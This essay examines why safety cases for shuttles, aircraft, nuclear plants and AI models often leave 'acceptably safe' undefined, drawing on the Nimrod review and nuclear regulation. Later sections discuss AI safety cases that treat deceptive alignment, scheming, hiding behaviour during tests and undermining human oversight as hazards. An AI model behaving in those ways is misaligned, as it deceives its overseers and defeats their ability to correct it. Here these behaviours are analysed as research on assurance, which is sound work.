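A safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so researchers have tried to automate part of the review. One approach translates the argument into formal logic so that a computer can check each step. Graydon shows why such a check misses equivocation. Given the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a logic program derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. A person would notice that "bank" has two meanings here, which the program can't detect because it processes only the symbol.

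Graydon also re-examined the 45 fallacies from Greenwell's study of three real safety cases. None was strictly formal, meaning detectable from the structure of the argument alone. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed or discussed formal safety arguments and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them, though formal checking may still catch errors that people miss.

*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to catch some informal fallacies as well. Safety case authors would write claims with a fixed vocabulary, in which "is safe" and "is reliable" are separate symbols, so nobody could swap one for the other unnoticed. The program would also look for missing premises. If someone argued that the shuttle is safe because its detection software and braking software are both safe, the program would flag the missing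 premise about how the two interact, which is the premise that failed when the shuttle braked for a poster.

However, the author could pass the program's check by adding the premise without testing whether it is true. The vocabulary prevents confusion between "safe" and "reliable", but it uses the same symbol, "is safe", for a component and for the whole system, so the meaning can still shift from a safe component to a safe shuttle. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they had not adequately evaluated their method. They suggest running it on the cases that Greenwell's team had reviewed, which would have been a good test.

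Language models can process ordinary sentences without a fixed vocabulary. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing against a set of criteria. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most of the models reviewed the cases fairly well. But some reviews were too generic to be useful, and some contained invented details. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the results.

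These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable and probably write better reviews. The scores measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, not the share of known faults that a model finds. Measuring that share would require safety cases with an agreed list of faults, and Greenwell's study shows how hard it is for even two people to agree on such a list. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) is about grading the objections that language models write.

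In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (May 2025), Graydon and Lehman set out to check whether there was "any science behind the buzz". They quote a roadmap from the American aviation regulator suggesting that AI could also generate certification documents. A good model could easily detect that the shuttle's safety case never defines "acceptably safe". But it couldn't find the intended threshold if nobody had chosen one, and a model that wrote the safety case might add a threshold that nobody at the company had considered.

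### How differently people read the same words

Psychologists have better data on how people interpret vague words, although not from safety cases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines its probability terms, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the intended probabilities. In an experiment published in 2009, the answers varied widely and depended partly on people's views about climate change. In a larger study in 24 countries, published in 2014, the answers were typically closer to 50% than the official meanings were. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought the answers closer to the official meanings.

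These results apply only partly to "acceptably safe". The participants were laypeople, whereas engineers in one industry may share a convention about what the phrase means. Readers can also be wrong about "very likely" because it has an official meaning, which "acceptably safe" often lacks. However, "acceptably" gives readers more to disagree about because it involves a value judgement as well as a probability. The findings probably apply best to readers without an engineering background, such as the members of the town's franchising body. For them, stating the injury limit in the top-level claim should work better than leaving it in a separate policy document.

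Researchers could easily run the two-reviewer test as a real experiment by giving 20 reviewers the complete future accident record of an imaginary shuttle and asking each of them whether the shuttle is acceptably safe. Graydon suggests similarly measuring how assessors judge whether evidence is sufficient, and points out that if their answers are very different, at least some must be wrong. That wouldn't follow for an undefined claim, which has no correct answer.

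### What researchers have tested since 2016

Numbers can also give a false impression of rigour. Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed proposals for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. The proposals typically included one example in which the calculation gave a plausible result. According to Rushby (2017), Graydon and Holloway altered the examples from 12 proposals and got implausible results from every method. Rushby attributes this to the methods treating a safety case as a collection of evidence and leaving out the logic of the argument. Such a method could produce a figure of 95% confidence that the shuttle is "acceptably safe" even if nobody had defined the phrase.

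The gap extends beyond safety cases. Graydon and Holloway found in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what "working" would mean.

Researchers have since added mostly opinions and hypotheses. A 2017 NASA study identified seven claims about the benefits of assurance cases, such as that they organise information better than conventional methods. But Habli and colleagues point out that the study relied entirely on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) also studied experts' perceptions. In 2020, Graydon derived hypotheses that would be easier to test, but Habli and colleagues found that these hypotheses didn't form a coherent whole.

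Habli and colleagues outline a study that could show whether clearer arguments prevent accidents. It would compare a structured safety argument with two alternatives, a detailed hazard log and the usual certification documents for aircraft software, by counting safety incidents over five years. They suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, which engineers understand well, but might reduce incidents for software that steers an uncrewed aircraft on the ground. The driverless shuttle is more like the second system. Until someone runs such a study, the evidence that a bad safety case can contribute to deaths comes mainly from inquiries, such as the one into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

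## Why organisations and regulators leave the claim vague

Engineers have known for decades that "acceptably safe" needs a definition, yet safety cases still often lack one. The best evidence about the reasons comes from two British inquiries, one into a fatal fire on a military aircraft and the other into why nuclear projects cost so much.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the UK government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage.

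The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case that should have found this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the ministry's project team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance*, a review in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave (2017) writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that it produced a large amount of paper stating that the aircraft was "safe".

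The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the project reached that conclusion. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" (not fully dealt with) and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed the duct fire as "tolerable". BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failing to follow its own procedures, in a *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

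Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because only about half of it covered the equipment that probably caused the fire, the permanent refuelling system that BAE Systems' predecessor fitted in about 1989. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* cites the review's observation that, judged by past incidents alone, the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha platform could also have seemed safe the day before their disasters.

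### How much was the wording to blame?

Most of the errors investigators found in the Nimrod safety case were in clear statements. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, lists several of these errors in its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| The area around the duct had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
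| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings had leaked about 30 times in 1988 alone |

All four statements were falsifiable, and a mechanic could probably have refuted the first three in an afternoon. If the number in the fourth referred to leaks per aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously, and the RAF had a few dozen. But apparently nobody compared the estimate with the maintenance records, and a precise top-level claim would not have helped people who didn't check the precise claims below it.

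Other failings had even less to do with wording. The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without proper supervision. Its parent organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave concluded that the cuts and constant reorganisation distracted people from safety.

The wording may still have mattered at the handover. "Safe" sets no limit on the number of open hazards, so BAE Systems could leave 40% of them open without visibly contradicting the conclusion. If the claim had been that engineers had assessed and dealt with every hazard, the hazard list would have shown at once that it was false. Haddon-Cave agreed with the York safety researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". "Controlled" needs a definition as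 much as "safe" does, but it at least directs attention to individual hazards. The change might not have saved the Nimrod, because the project team would presumably have counted the duct fire as controlled after classing it as "tolerable".

Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases were "self-fulfilling" is about a separate fault, which is that they set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. Hawkins notes that Leveson makes a similar criticism, which she calls confirmation bias. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she adds that reviewers have the same bias as authors. Replacing "safe" with a number would not fix this, because an engineer can start from the belief that the shuttle injures fewer than 3 people per 100,000 km and look only for evidence that agrees. But a number does make it easier for someone else to find evidence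 against the claim.

### Too much caution in nuclear power

Fingleton's 2025 review of nuclear regulation reports that regulators are often happy to say "not good enough" but unwilling to say what good enough looks like, because they see that as the operator's job. With the threshold undefined, operators often seem to add safety measures they consider unnecessary, because they expect an argument with the regulator to cost more.

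Their reasoning applies to the shuttle. The second radar costs £200,000 and brings benefits worth £50,000. Suppose the agency calls the shuttle's sensors "not good enough", and contesting this would delay the service by four months, at a cost of £80,000 a month. The operator would save £120,000 by fitting the radar, even if it were certain to win the argument. If the agency had published a threshold, the operator could have checked its sensors against it before applying.

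One of Fingleton's case studies describes a dispute over applying Sizewell B's 30 cm limit on lifting fuel to Hitachi-GE's boiling-water reactor, which had its spent fuel pool on an upper floor. The limit was precise, but nobody had settled whether it applied to a different kind of reactor. One alternative to the design was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. Some alternatives would have increased the risk. By the time the regulator accepted the original design, the dispute had caused considerable delay and expense.

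In the second case, the developer added expensive air filters. They reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit, or 0.0001 millisieverts a year for a member of the public. A passenger on a single transatlantic flight receives about 800 times that dose. By the standard model of radiation risk, the filters lower a person's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million.

Sometimes operators don't ask the regulator what it would accept. One told Fingleton's team that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because the regulator would not have liked it. The regulator said nobody had asked. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. So challenging a regulator can save time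 and money, at least for a large organisation with a strong technical case.

The two industries probably differ because of who could refuse approval. The Nimrod's project team wanted to keep the aircraft flying, and its independent adviser did not resist. Nuclear operators face a regulator who can stop a project and gets little credit for approving one. If nobody has defined "safe enough", people tend to settle on whatever will be accepted by those who can refuse. A company that sets its own threshold, as AI developers mostly do, is in this respect closer to the Nimrod team than to a nuclear operator.

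### Reasons to avoid a precise claim

Fear of legal liability is the most obvious reason and a plausible one, though neither inquiry documents a company that chose vague wording for legal protection. If the shuttle's operator promises fewer than 3 injuries per 100,000 km and there are 5, an injured passenger's lawyer can quote the promise in court. A claim that the shuttle is "acceptably safe" is much less useful to the lawyer. But vague wording would give limited protection, because a British employer on trial has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable, whatever its safety case claims. Haddon-Cave still singled out eight of the people who had worked on the Nimrod safety case for significant criticism.

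Officials may also be reluctant to publish a number of deaths they would tolerate, though the evidence for this is mixed. HSE did publish tolerable levels of risk after the inquiry into Sizewell B recommended it, but it expressed them as a yearly risk to one person. A risk of 1 in a million sounds negligible, yet if everybody in Britain bore it, nearly 70 people would die each year. Fingleton found that the government had not made clear what counts as tolerable in nuclear power and had left regulators to decide, but he doesn't show that ministers did this for fear of bad headlines.

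There is testimony that regulators keep their options open, but their motive is harder to establish. Flexibility lets inspectors respond to dangers that the guidance missed, and it protects them from having approved a threshold that later proves too lenient. It also makes approval less predictable for operators. Fingleton reports that at Winfrith, a closed reactor site, a change of regulators caused an approved plan for removing asbestos to be withdrawn after four years of work. The site's nuclear licence holder had to obtain an asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. The work did not change, but the delay cost about £8.5 million. The case shows that regulatory discretion can be expensive, but it does not show that regulators left their standards vague to keep that discretion.

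Haddon-Cave found that outside consultants produced long safety cases partly to justify their invoices, and that safety cases tended to give the answer the customer wanted. He also quotes a senior railway inspector who told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Fingleton describes nuclear consultancies that thrive on complexity and have little incentive to be efficient. This is good evidence that outsourcing makes safety cases longer, and some evidence that it makes them worse. The link to vague claims is an inference. Consultants are not paid more for writing "acceptably safe" than for writing a number, but a consultant whose client wants approval has little reason to propose a threshold that the system might fail.

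A vague phrase also makes agreement possible. The school, the hospital and the operator could all sign a statement that the shuttle must be "acceptably safe", but they would immediately disagree about a limit on hard braking. This point rests almost entirely on argument, although the aftermath of the Nimrod fire illustrates the risk of postponing such disagreements. Defense Industry Daily's *Coroner Delivers Scathing Indictment of UK Nimrod Fleet, Procedures* reports that in May 2008 the coroner said the fleet should not fly until it met ALARP standards. Haddon-Cave replied that the coroner had misunderstood ALARP. The coroner may have been wrong, but the two officials discovered that they read the test differently only after 14 people had died.

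### The case for open wording

Before 1974, British law relied on detailed rules, which fell behind technology because, as the Military Aviation Authority explains, nobody had the resources to keep them up to date. The Health and Safety at Work Act therefore set general goals. Engineers can meet a general goal with a design that lawmakers never imagined, whereas a rule that every bus must have a brake pedal would make no sense for the shuttle.

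Open wording is also supposed to keep responsibility with the operator, who knows the system best. After Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". If a regulator announces that 3 injuries per 100,000 km is good enough, the operator may stop looking for improvements once it reaches 2.9, and may blame the regulator after an accident.

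The Nimrod counts against this argument. Its project team had the responsibility but, in Haddon-Cave's words, "outsourced its thinking". Hardly any of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base knew that the safety case existed. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, unlike Cullen, also describe the prime purpose of a safety case as a demonstration to the regulator. An operator who writes for that reader will probably try to guess the regulator's threshold instead of choosing its own.

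The best evidence for open wording is what happens to numbers after regulators publish them. ONR's lower targets for radiation doses are meant to mark the point where inspectors stop asking for improvements, but Fingleton finds that operators and regulators treat them as requirements. Some people in the industry also mistakenly call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice". Regulators can also tighten the numbers as performance improves. In 2006, the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed. If the town did the same with the shuttle, an operator that promised fewer than 3 injuries and achieved 1 might face a limit of 1 the following year, which would give it a reason never to publish a number.

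Vagueness may partly cause this tendency, however. When nobody will say what is good enough, operators have good reason to rely on any number they can find, including one meant only for inspectors. A threshold that clearly marked where the obligation ended might be less likely to creep, provided regulators did not tighten it whenever an operator did better.

Defenders of the current approach reply that the targets are only guidance and do not bind operators. The legal duty to make reasonably practicable improvements continues below the lower target, so the law does not allow an inspector to promise that a certain dose is always good enough. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, and it puts more of the blame on the law and on the government that left tolerability undefined. But it doesn't explain why an inspector could not tell a particular operator which further measure seems reasonable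 and why.

### How common are these problems?

Fingleton writes that operators "rarely" challenge regulators and "often" add unnecessary controls, but gives no counts. His report also doesn't cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. That may have made them more honest, but outsiders can't check their stories or hear the inspectors' accounts of the same events. The government had asked for proposals to speed up nuclear projects, and some respondents would benefit from cheaper regulation. Many complaints that safety cases aren't worth their cost are also anecdotal, according to Habli and colleagues.

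The two inquiries also started from opposite failures, since an accident inquiry will mostly find too little caution and a review of expensive projects will mostly find too much. Neither examined a representative sample of safety cases, including those that led to safe systems at a reasonable cost. Without such a sample, nobody can tell how much the wording matters. If 95% of all safety cases claimed that a system was "acceptably safe", about 95% of those that preceded an accident would claim it too, even if the phrase had never caused one.

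## General-purpose AI and the missing intended function

The developer of a general-purpose AI model would struggle to replace "acceptably safe" with something precise, even if it wanted to. A British defence standard from 2007, which Feakins and colleagues quote, says a safety case has to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The shuttle's application is carrying passengers from the station to the hospital, but people use a general-purpose model for tax returns, love letters, software and so many other things that its developer can't list them all.

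### How much depends on the function

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In a care home it works beside frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers need to know which job the robot will do to choose between these precautions.

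The usual methods for finding hazards also start from a function. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each thing the system should do and asks how it might deviate. For example, a shuttle that should stop at the crossing could stop too late, too suddenly or not at all, and each deviation suggests a hazard. Khlaaf uses a standard definition of failure, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or can't perform it within specified limits. Misuse is use for a purpose other than the intended one. If a teenager rides a skateboard off the shuttle's wheelchair ramp, this is obviously misuse because everybody knows what the ramp is for.

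### What a general assistant lacks

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines general-purpose AI systems as those that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. They include agents, which plan and act by themselves, such as by controlling a computer. For example, a developer might sell an assistant that writes code for a bank, advises a clinic's patients, and acts as an agent to book travel for any subscriber.

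| | Shuttle | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Carry passengers along one route | Whatever users ask for, within limits |
| Environment | One town, in stated conditions | Any conversation, with any tools a customer connects |
| Hazards | A log that engineers can check against the function | An open list |
| Uses to test | Trips along the route | No fixed population |
| Failure or misuse? | The function usually settles it | Often open to argument |

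*ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots that take instructions in ordinary language, explains why the hazard list is open-ended. Existing methods for identifying hazards start from a fixed list of functions, such as "Navigate" and "Lift". A user who tells a robot to heat soup in a metal tin in the microwave creates a hazard that may not be on any list. The shuttle's hazard log can also be incomplete, since nobody thought of a coat caught in a closing door. But the shuttle's engineers could at least go through a trip from boarding to arrival and ask what might go wrong at each stage.

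Test results are hard to interpret without a fixed population of uses. Suppose the developer tests the assistant on 3,000 conversations typical of its current customers and finds no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, fewer than 1 in 1,000 such conversations should contain one. But suppose only 30 of the 3,000 were about medicines, and the assistant answers 1 in 50 questions about medicines dangerously. The test had a 55% chance of missing the problem. If a clinic then uses the assistant only for questions about medicines, its patients will get dangerous answers at 20 times the developer's limit. The developer could test medical questions separately once it knew about the clinic, but the next customer might be a law firm, which would need different tests.

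Without a stated intended function, there is also no clear line between failure and misuse. Suppose the assistant writes a program that searches a network for computers with weak passwords. If a bank's security team asked for it, the assistant did its job. If a thief asked for it, this was misuse. If the assistant was working as an agent and wrote and ran the same program while trying to fix a printer, most people would call it a failure. A developer that has never stated what the assistant is for can make an immunizing move after an accident by choosing the most convenient of these descriptions.

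Habli defines AI safety as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The words "the use of" make safety depend on what people do with a model. He considers hazard analysis feasible, though challenging, for AI with a specific purpose. It is much harder for general-purpose models, whose developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose.

Customers may not specify a purpose either. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, points out that an organisation building a narrow AI tool had to describe and measure the task first, which forced it to consider safety. A police force that buys access to a general model can skip this work and still have something that appears to do the job.

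### Safety in the abstract

Some critics conclude that nobody can make a safety case for a general-purpose model. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Like Leveson, he regards safety as a property of a whole system, including its users and the organisation around it, so a model can be reliable by itself but not safe by itself.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, likewise hold that nobody can effectively evaluate safety in the abstract. They accuse AI developers of borrowing the term "safety case" without its established meaning. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, mentioned a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West consider this backwards because society should first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and the safety case should then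 show that the system meets that threshold. They also criticise claims that a model will not "autonomously" try to "undermine" safety measures or cause a "catastrophe", because the developers define none of these words.

Their demand for thresholds and definitions is sound. But they are mainly concerned with military AI, where a buyer usually has a particular job in mind, so insisting on a context is less of a burden. Their claim that a dangerous capability is not a hazard in the traditional sense is less convincing. ISO/IEC's guide defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a model that could help design a new pathogen seems to meet that definition before anyone has chosen an application for it.

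### One safety case per deployment

Khlaaf proposes giving general-purpose models an operational design domain and assessing the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. The domain covers the application, the people involved, the interfaces, the groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets that need protection. For the clinic, the domain might be answering adult patients' questions about repeat prescriptions through the clinic's website, with no access to medical records. The clinic could then write a claim that states the harm, the people exposed and the threshold.

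Knowing a system's intended function helps engineers decide what to measure. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe an AI model that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, including doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose can harm patients, so the team counted how often they occurred. Clinicians had made large changes in 3% of cases, while the model recommended them in 35%. After the team retrained the model to avoid such changes, it recommended them in 8%. A developer testing a general-purpose assistant would have had little reason to count changes in vasopressor dose.

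The approach can also find new dangers in how AI companies use their own models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applied established hazard-analysis methods to this internal deployment and identified hazardous scenarios that current risk frameworks don't address.

However, Habli notes that organisations deploying general-purpose AI can rarely examine the model and its training data well enough to estimate the likelihood of harm. Separate safety cases can also miss the combined risk. If 10,000 businesses each show that their yearly chance of a serious accident is below 1 in 10,000, there could still be almost one accident a year on average. And because they all use the same model, one flaw could cause hundreds of accidents in the same week. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and one business's safety case wouldn't cover the effects on the others.

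### A usage policy as the operating limits

If the developer instead keeps the assistant general and treats its usage policy as the operational design domain, the hazard list is still open-ended. An operational design domain specifies where a system should work, as the shuttle's does by limiting it to one route. A usage policy typically lists what customers must not do, so a policy that forbids weapons, fraud and stalking allows everything else, including uses that nobody has imagined.

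A policy also relies on the cooperation of the people most likely to cause harm. The shuttle can detect that it has left its route and stop, but the assistant can't easily check whether someone asking how to open a lock is a locksmith. If 99.99% of 100 million users obey the policy, 10,000 don't. A safety case that relies on the policy therefore needs evidence of how often the developer detects and stops violations. Without that evidence, the developer could dismiss every harmful use as a breach of the rules, much as the shuttle's operator blamed the low sun.

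### A specification of behaviour as the function

Some developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave. McDermid and colleagues describe an early edition of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, as containing broad objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours.

Such a document sets a standard that the assistant can fail to meet. If a rule forbids disclosing private addresses and the assistant gives a stranger somebody's private address, it has failed, even if the stranger tricked it. This partly restores the distinction between failure and misuse. The broad objectives are less useful, because two reviewers could read every conversation the assistant ever had and still disagree about whether it benefited humanity.

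Even a precise specification would not be enough, because a model, like the shuttle's braking software, can meet its specification and still cause harm. For example, a strict privacy rule might stop the assistant from telling the clinic about a patient's alarming symptoms. Whether a specification is adequate depends on how the model is used. The document is like a nurse's code of conduct, which covers how to treat patients but can't cover the hazards on a particular ward.

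### One claim per severe harm

Another option is to give up on a general claim of safety and make a separate claim about each severe harm. Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with a template in GSN. Its top claim is "{Frontier AI System} does not lead to {catastrophic impact} in {operational context}", where the author of a real safety case has to fill in the brackets. Below it are two hazards:

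- Deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others.
- Output that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For each hazard, a developer using the template argues that there are enough controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, the developer would filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model further to limit what it reveals, and monitor its answers once it is in use.

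The three stages reflect the paper's main criticism of "alignment safety cases", its name for those that AI developers and alignment researchers have proposed since 2024. They mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because aircraft don't crash in tests.

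Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. One influential framework covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a flaw in a model's goals becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm. A developer could answer that the flaw is a hazard either way, and that the threshold only limits which outcomes the claim covers. In that case, the claim should state the threshold so that nobody thinks it covers smaller harms.

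The template leaves some of these decisions open. Each risk must be "sufficiently controlled", but the template doesn't define "sufficiently". The list of hazards ends in "etc", the test results are given as "X%", and there are two definitions of deceptive alignment to choose from. Blanks are normal in a template, and this one requires a separate argument that the hazard list is complete. But an author could fill in every bracket and number and still leave "sufficiently" as vague as "acceptably".

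*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers dealt with such gaps in a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and found no definition of "severe harm". In other work, the company had said that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

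They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A claim about one harm therefore still has to specify the system, the environment and the threshold. But the company could have specified all three without listing everything people might do with Gemini.

### Bounding a harm without knowing the use

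Inability arguments are the best reply to the view that safety claims are impossible without a context. We don't need to specify an operational design domain to know that a 200-gram toy car can't crush anyone's foot. Similarly, if a model can't help design a nerve agent even when experts give it every advantage, it can't do so in a clinic or a bank either.

McDermid and colleagues compare dangerous AI capabilities to what aircraft engineers call "particular risks". The standard example is an engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, fuel and hydraulic lines. Engineers have to consider this wherever the aircraft flies. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues accept that some capabilities are concerning in any context, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight. They recommend ensuring with high confidence that models don't show these behaviours, instead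 of labelling them "safe" or "unsafe". Safety can be assessed once somebody has chosen a use for the model.

The reply has two limits. First, once a model is capable enough to help with a weapon, the developer has to rely on safeguards, and the risk again depends on the user. Habli and colleagues note that a non-expert who gets such help would also need hostile intentions and the resources to act on it to cause harm. Second, the clinic can't use a bound on catastrophic harm to estimate how often the assistant will recommend the wrong dose.

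### Separating the model from the system

The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), from a group at the University of York, is meant to combine claims about a model with claims about its use. It treats a general-purpose model as one built without explicit consideration of the final system. The safety case therefore has layers, with an ethics argument at the top about whether the benefits and risks are fairly distributed. Below it is a system argument that the whole system is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life", both inside and outside its intended operating context. One or more arguments about AI models support the system argument.

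For a general-purpose model, the lowest-layer claim is that its capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". The author argues, for each capability, either that it can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The template requires a definition of "unacceptable outcomes" but doesn't supply one. Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that recent attempts to improve general safety arguments still lack concrete risk thresholds applies to this template. The wording also changes from "unacceptable" to "sufficiently safe" between layers, so the author has to show that the lower claim supports the higher one.

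Suppose the developer shows that the assistant, when told not to recommend doses, still does so in at most 1 in 1,000 relevant conversations. The clinic expects 200,000 such conversations a year, so up to 200 could include a recommendation. If a pharmacist reviews every conversation and misses 5% of the recommendations, up to 10 a year will go unnoticed. Neither organisation could have calculated this alone. The result assumes that the developer's test questions resembled the clinic's and that the pharmacist doesn't tend to miss the cases where the assistant goes wrong.

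The car industry has tried something similar under ISO 26262, which lets a supplier analyse a component "out of context", before anyone has chosen a vehicle for it. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because a car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle, or some other arrangement, and the analysis had to cover them all. An AI model has far more possible arrangements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that a model's risks can change when someone trains it further or builds it into a larger system. The developer would therefore have to state which changes invalidate its claims, and the clinic would have to check again after each update.

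Someone also has to write the upper layers. The clinic can do so for its patients, but a subscriber who uses the assistant directly has no organisation in between, so the developer would have to write the system argument for those users. It could start with the most common uses, which it can find in its own records, and state which uses the argument doesn't yet cover.

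## What AI developers claim about their models

Frontier AI developers publish two kinds of document about severe risks. A frontier safety framework is a company policy on how to test future models and which precautions to take. A risk report assesses models that already exist. Neither has to be a full safety case, but companies use the claims in both to justify releasing models or using them internally.

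### Three claims and seven details

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as low. Misalignment here roughly means that a model acts on reasoning that an informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. Google DeepMind promised in its September 2025 revision of the *Frontier Safety Framework* to conduct reviews before external launches to show that risks were at "manageable levels". Both promises apply to any model that becomes capable enough, whereas Anthropic's claim is about particular models.

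| What the claim must state | Anthropic: risk is "low" | OpenAI: risk is "sufficiently" minimised | Google DeepMind: risk is "manageable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Mainly Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Any model with High capability | Any model that reaches a critical capability level |
| Harm | Catastrophic harm, mostly through eight listed pathways | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
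| People exposed | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Environment | Internal and external use | Deployment | External launch |
| Period | Models as of 15 July 2026, with no end date | None | None |
| Threshold | No number | No number | No number |
| Required confidence | Words such as "unlikely" | None | None |

OpenAI defines the harm most exactly, but under its definition, an attack that killed 300 people with a model's help would not count as severe harm unless it also caused enormous damage. None of the companies states how much remaining risk it would accept, so two reviewers who knew that a model would contribute to one catastrophe every 2,000 years could still disagree about whether its risk was low, sufficiently minimised or manageable.

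### Capability thresholds instead of acceptable risk

The frameworks are more specific about what models can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how such thresholds should work. The developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate, expressed as a probability and severity of harm. It then writes rules stating that if a measure of the model's capability reaches a certain value, a measure of the safeguards must reach a corresponding value. The developer should also explain why following the rule keeps the risk within its tolerance, and should stop if it can't meet the requirement.

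Developers have mostly written rules that don't state how much risk is acceptable, so they use the capability threshold as the risk acceptance criterion. They treat a model below the threshold as acceptable without further safeguards, although the threshold describes only the model, while risk also depends on who uses it and how often.

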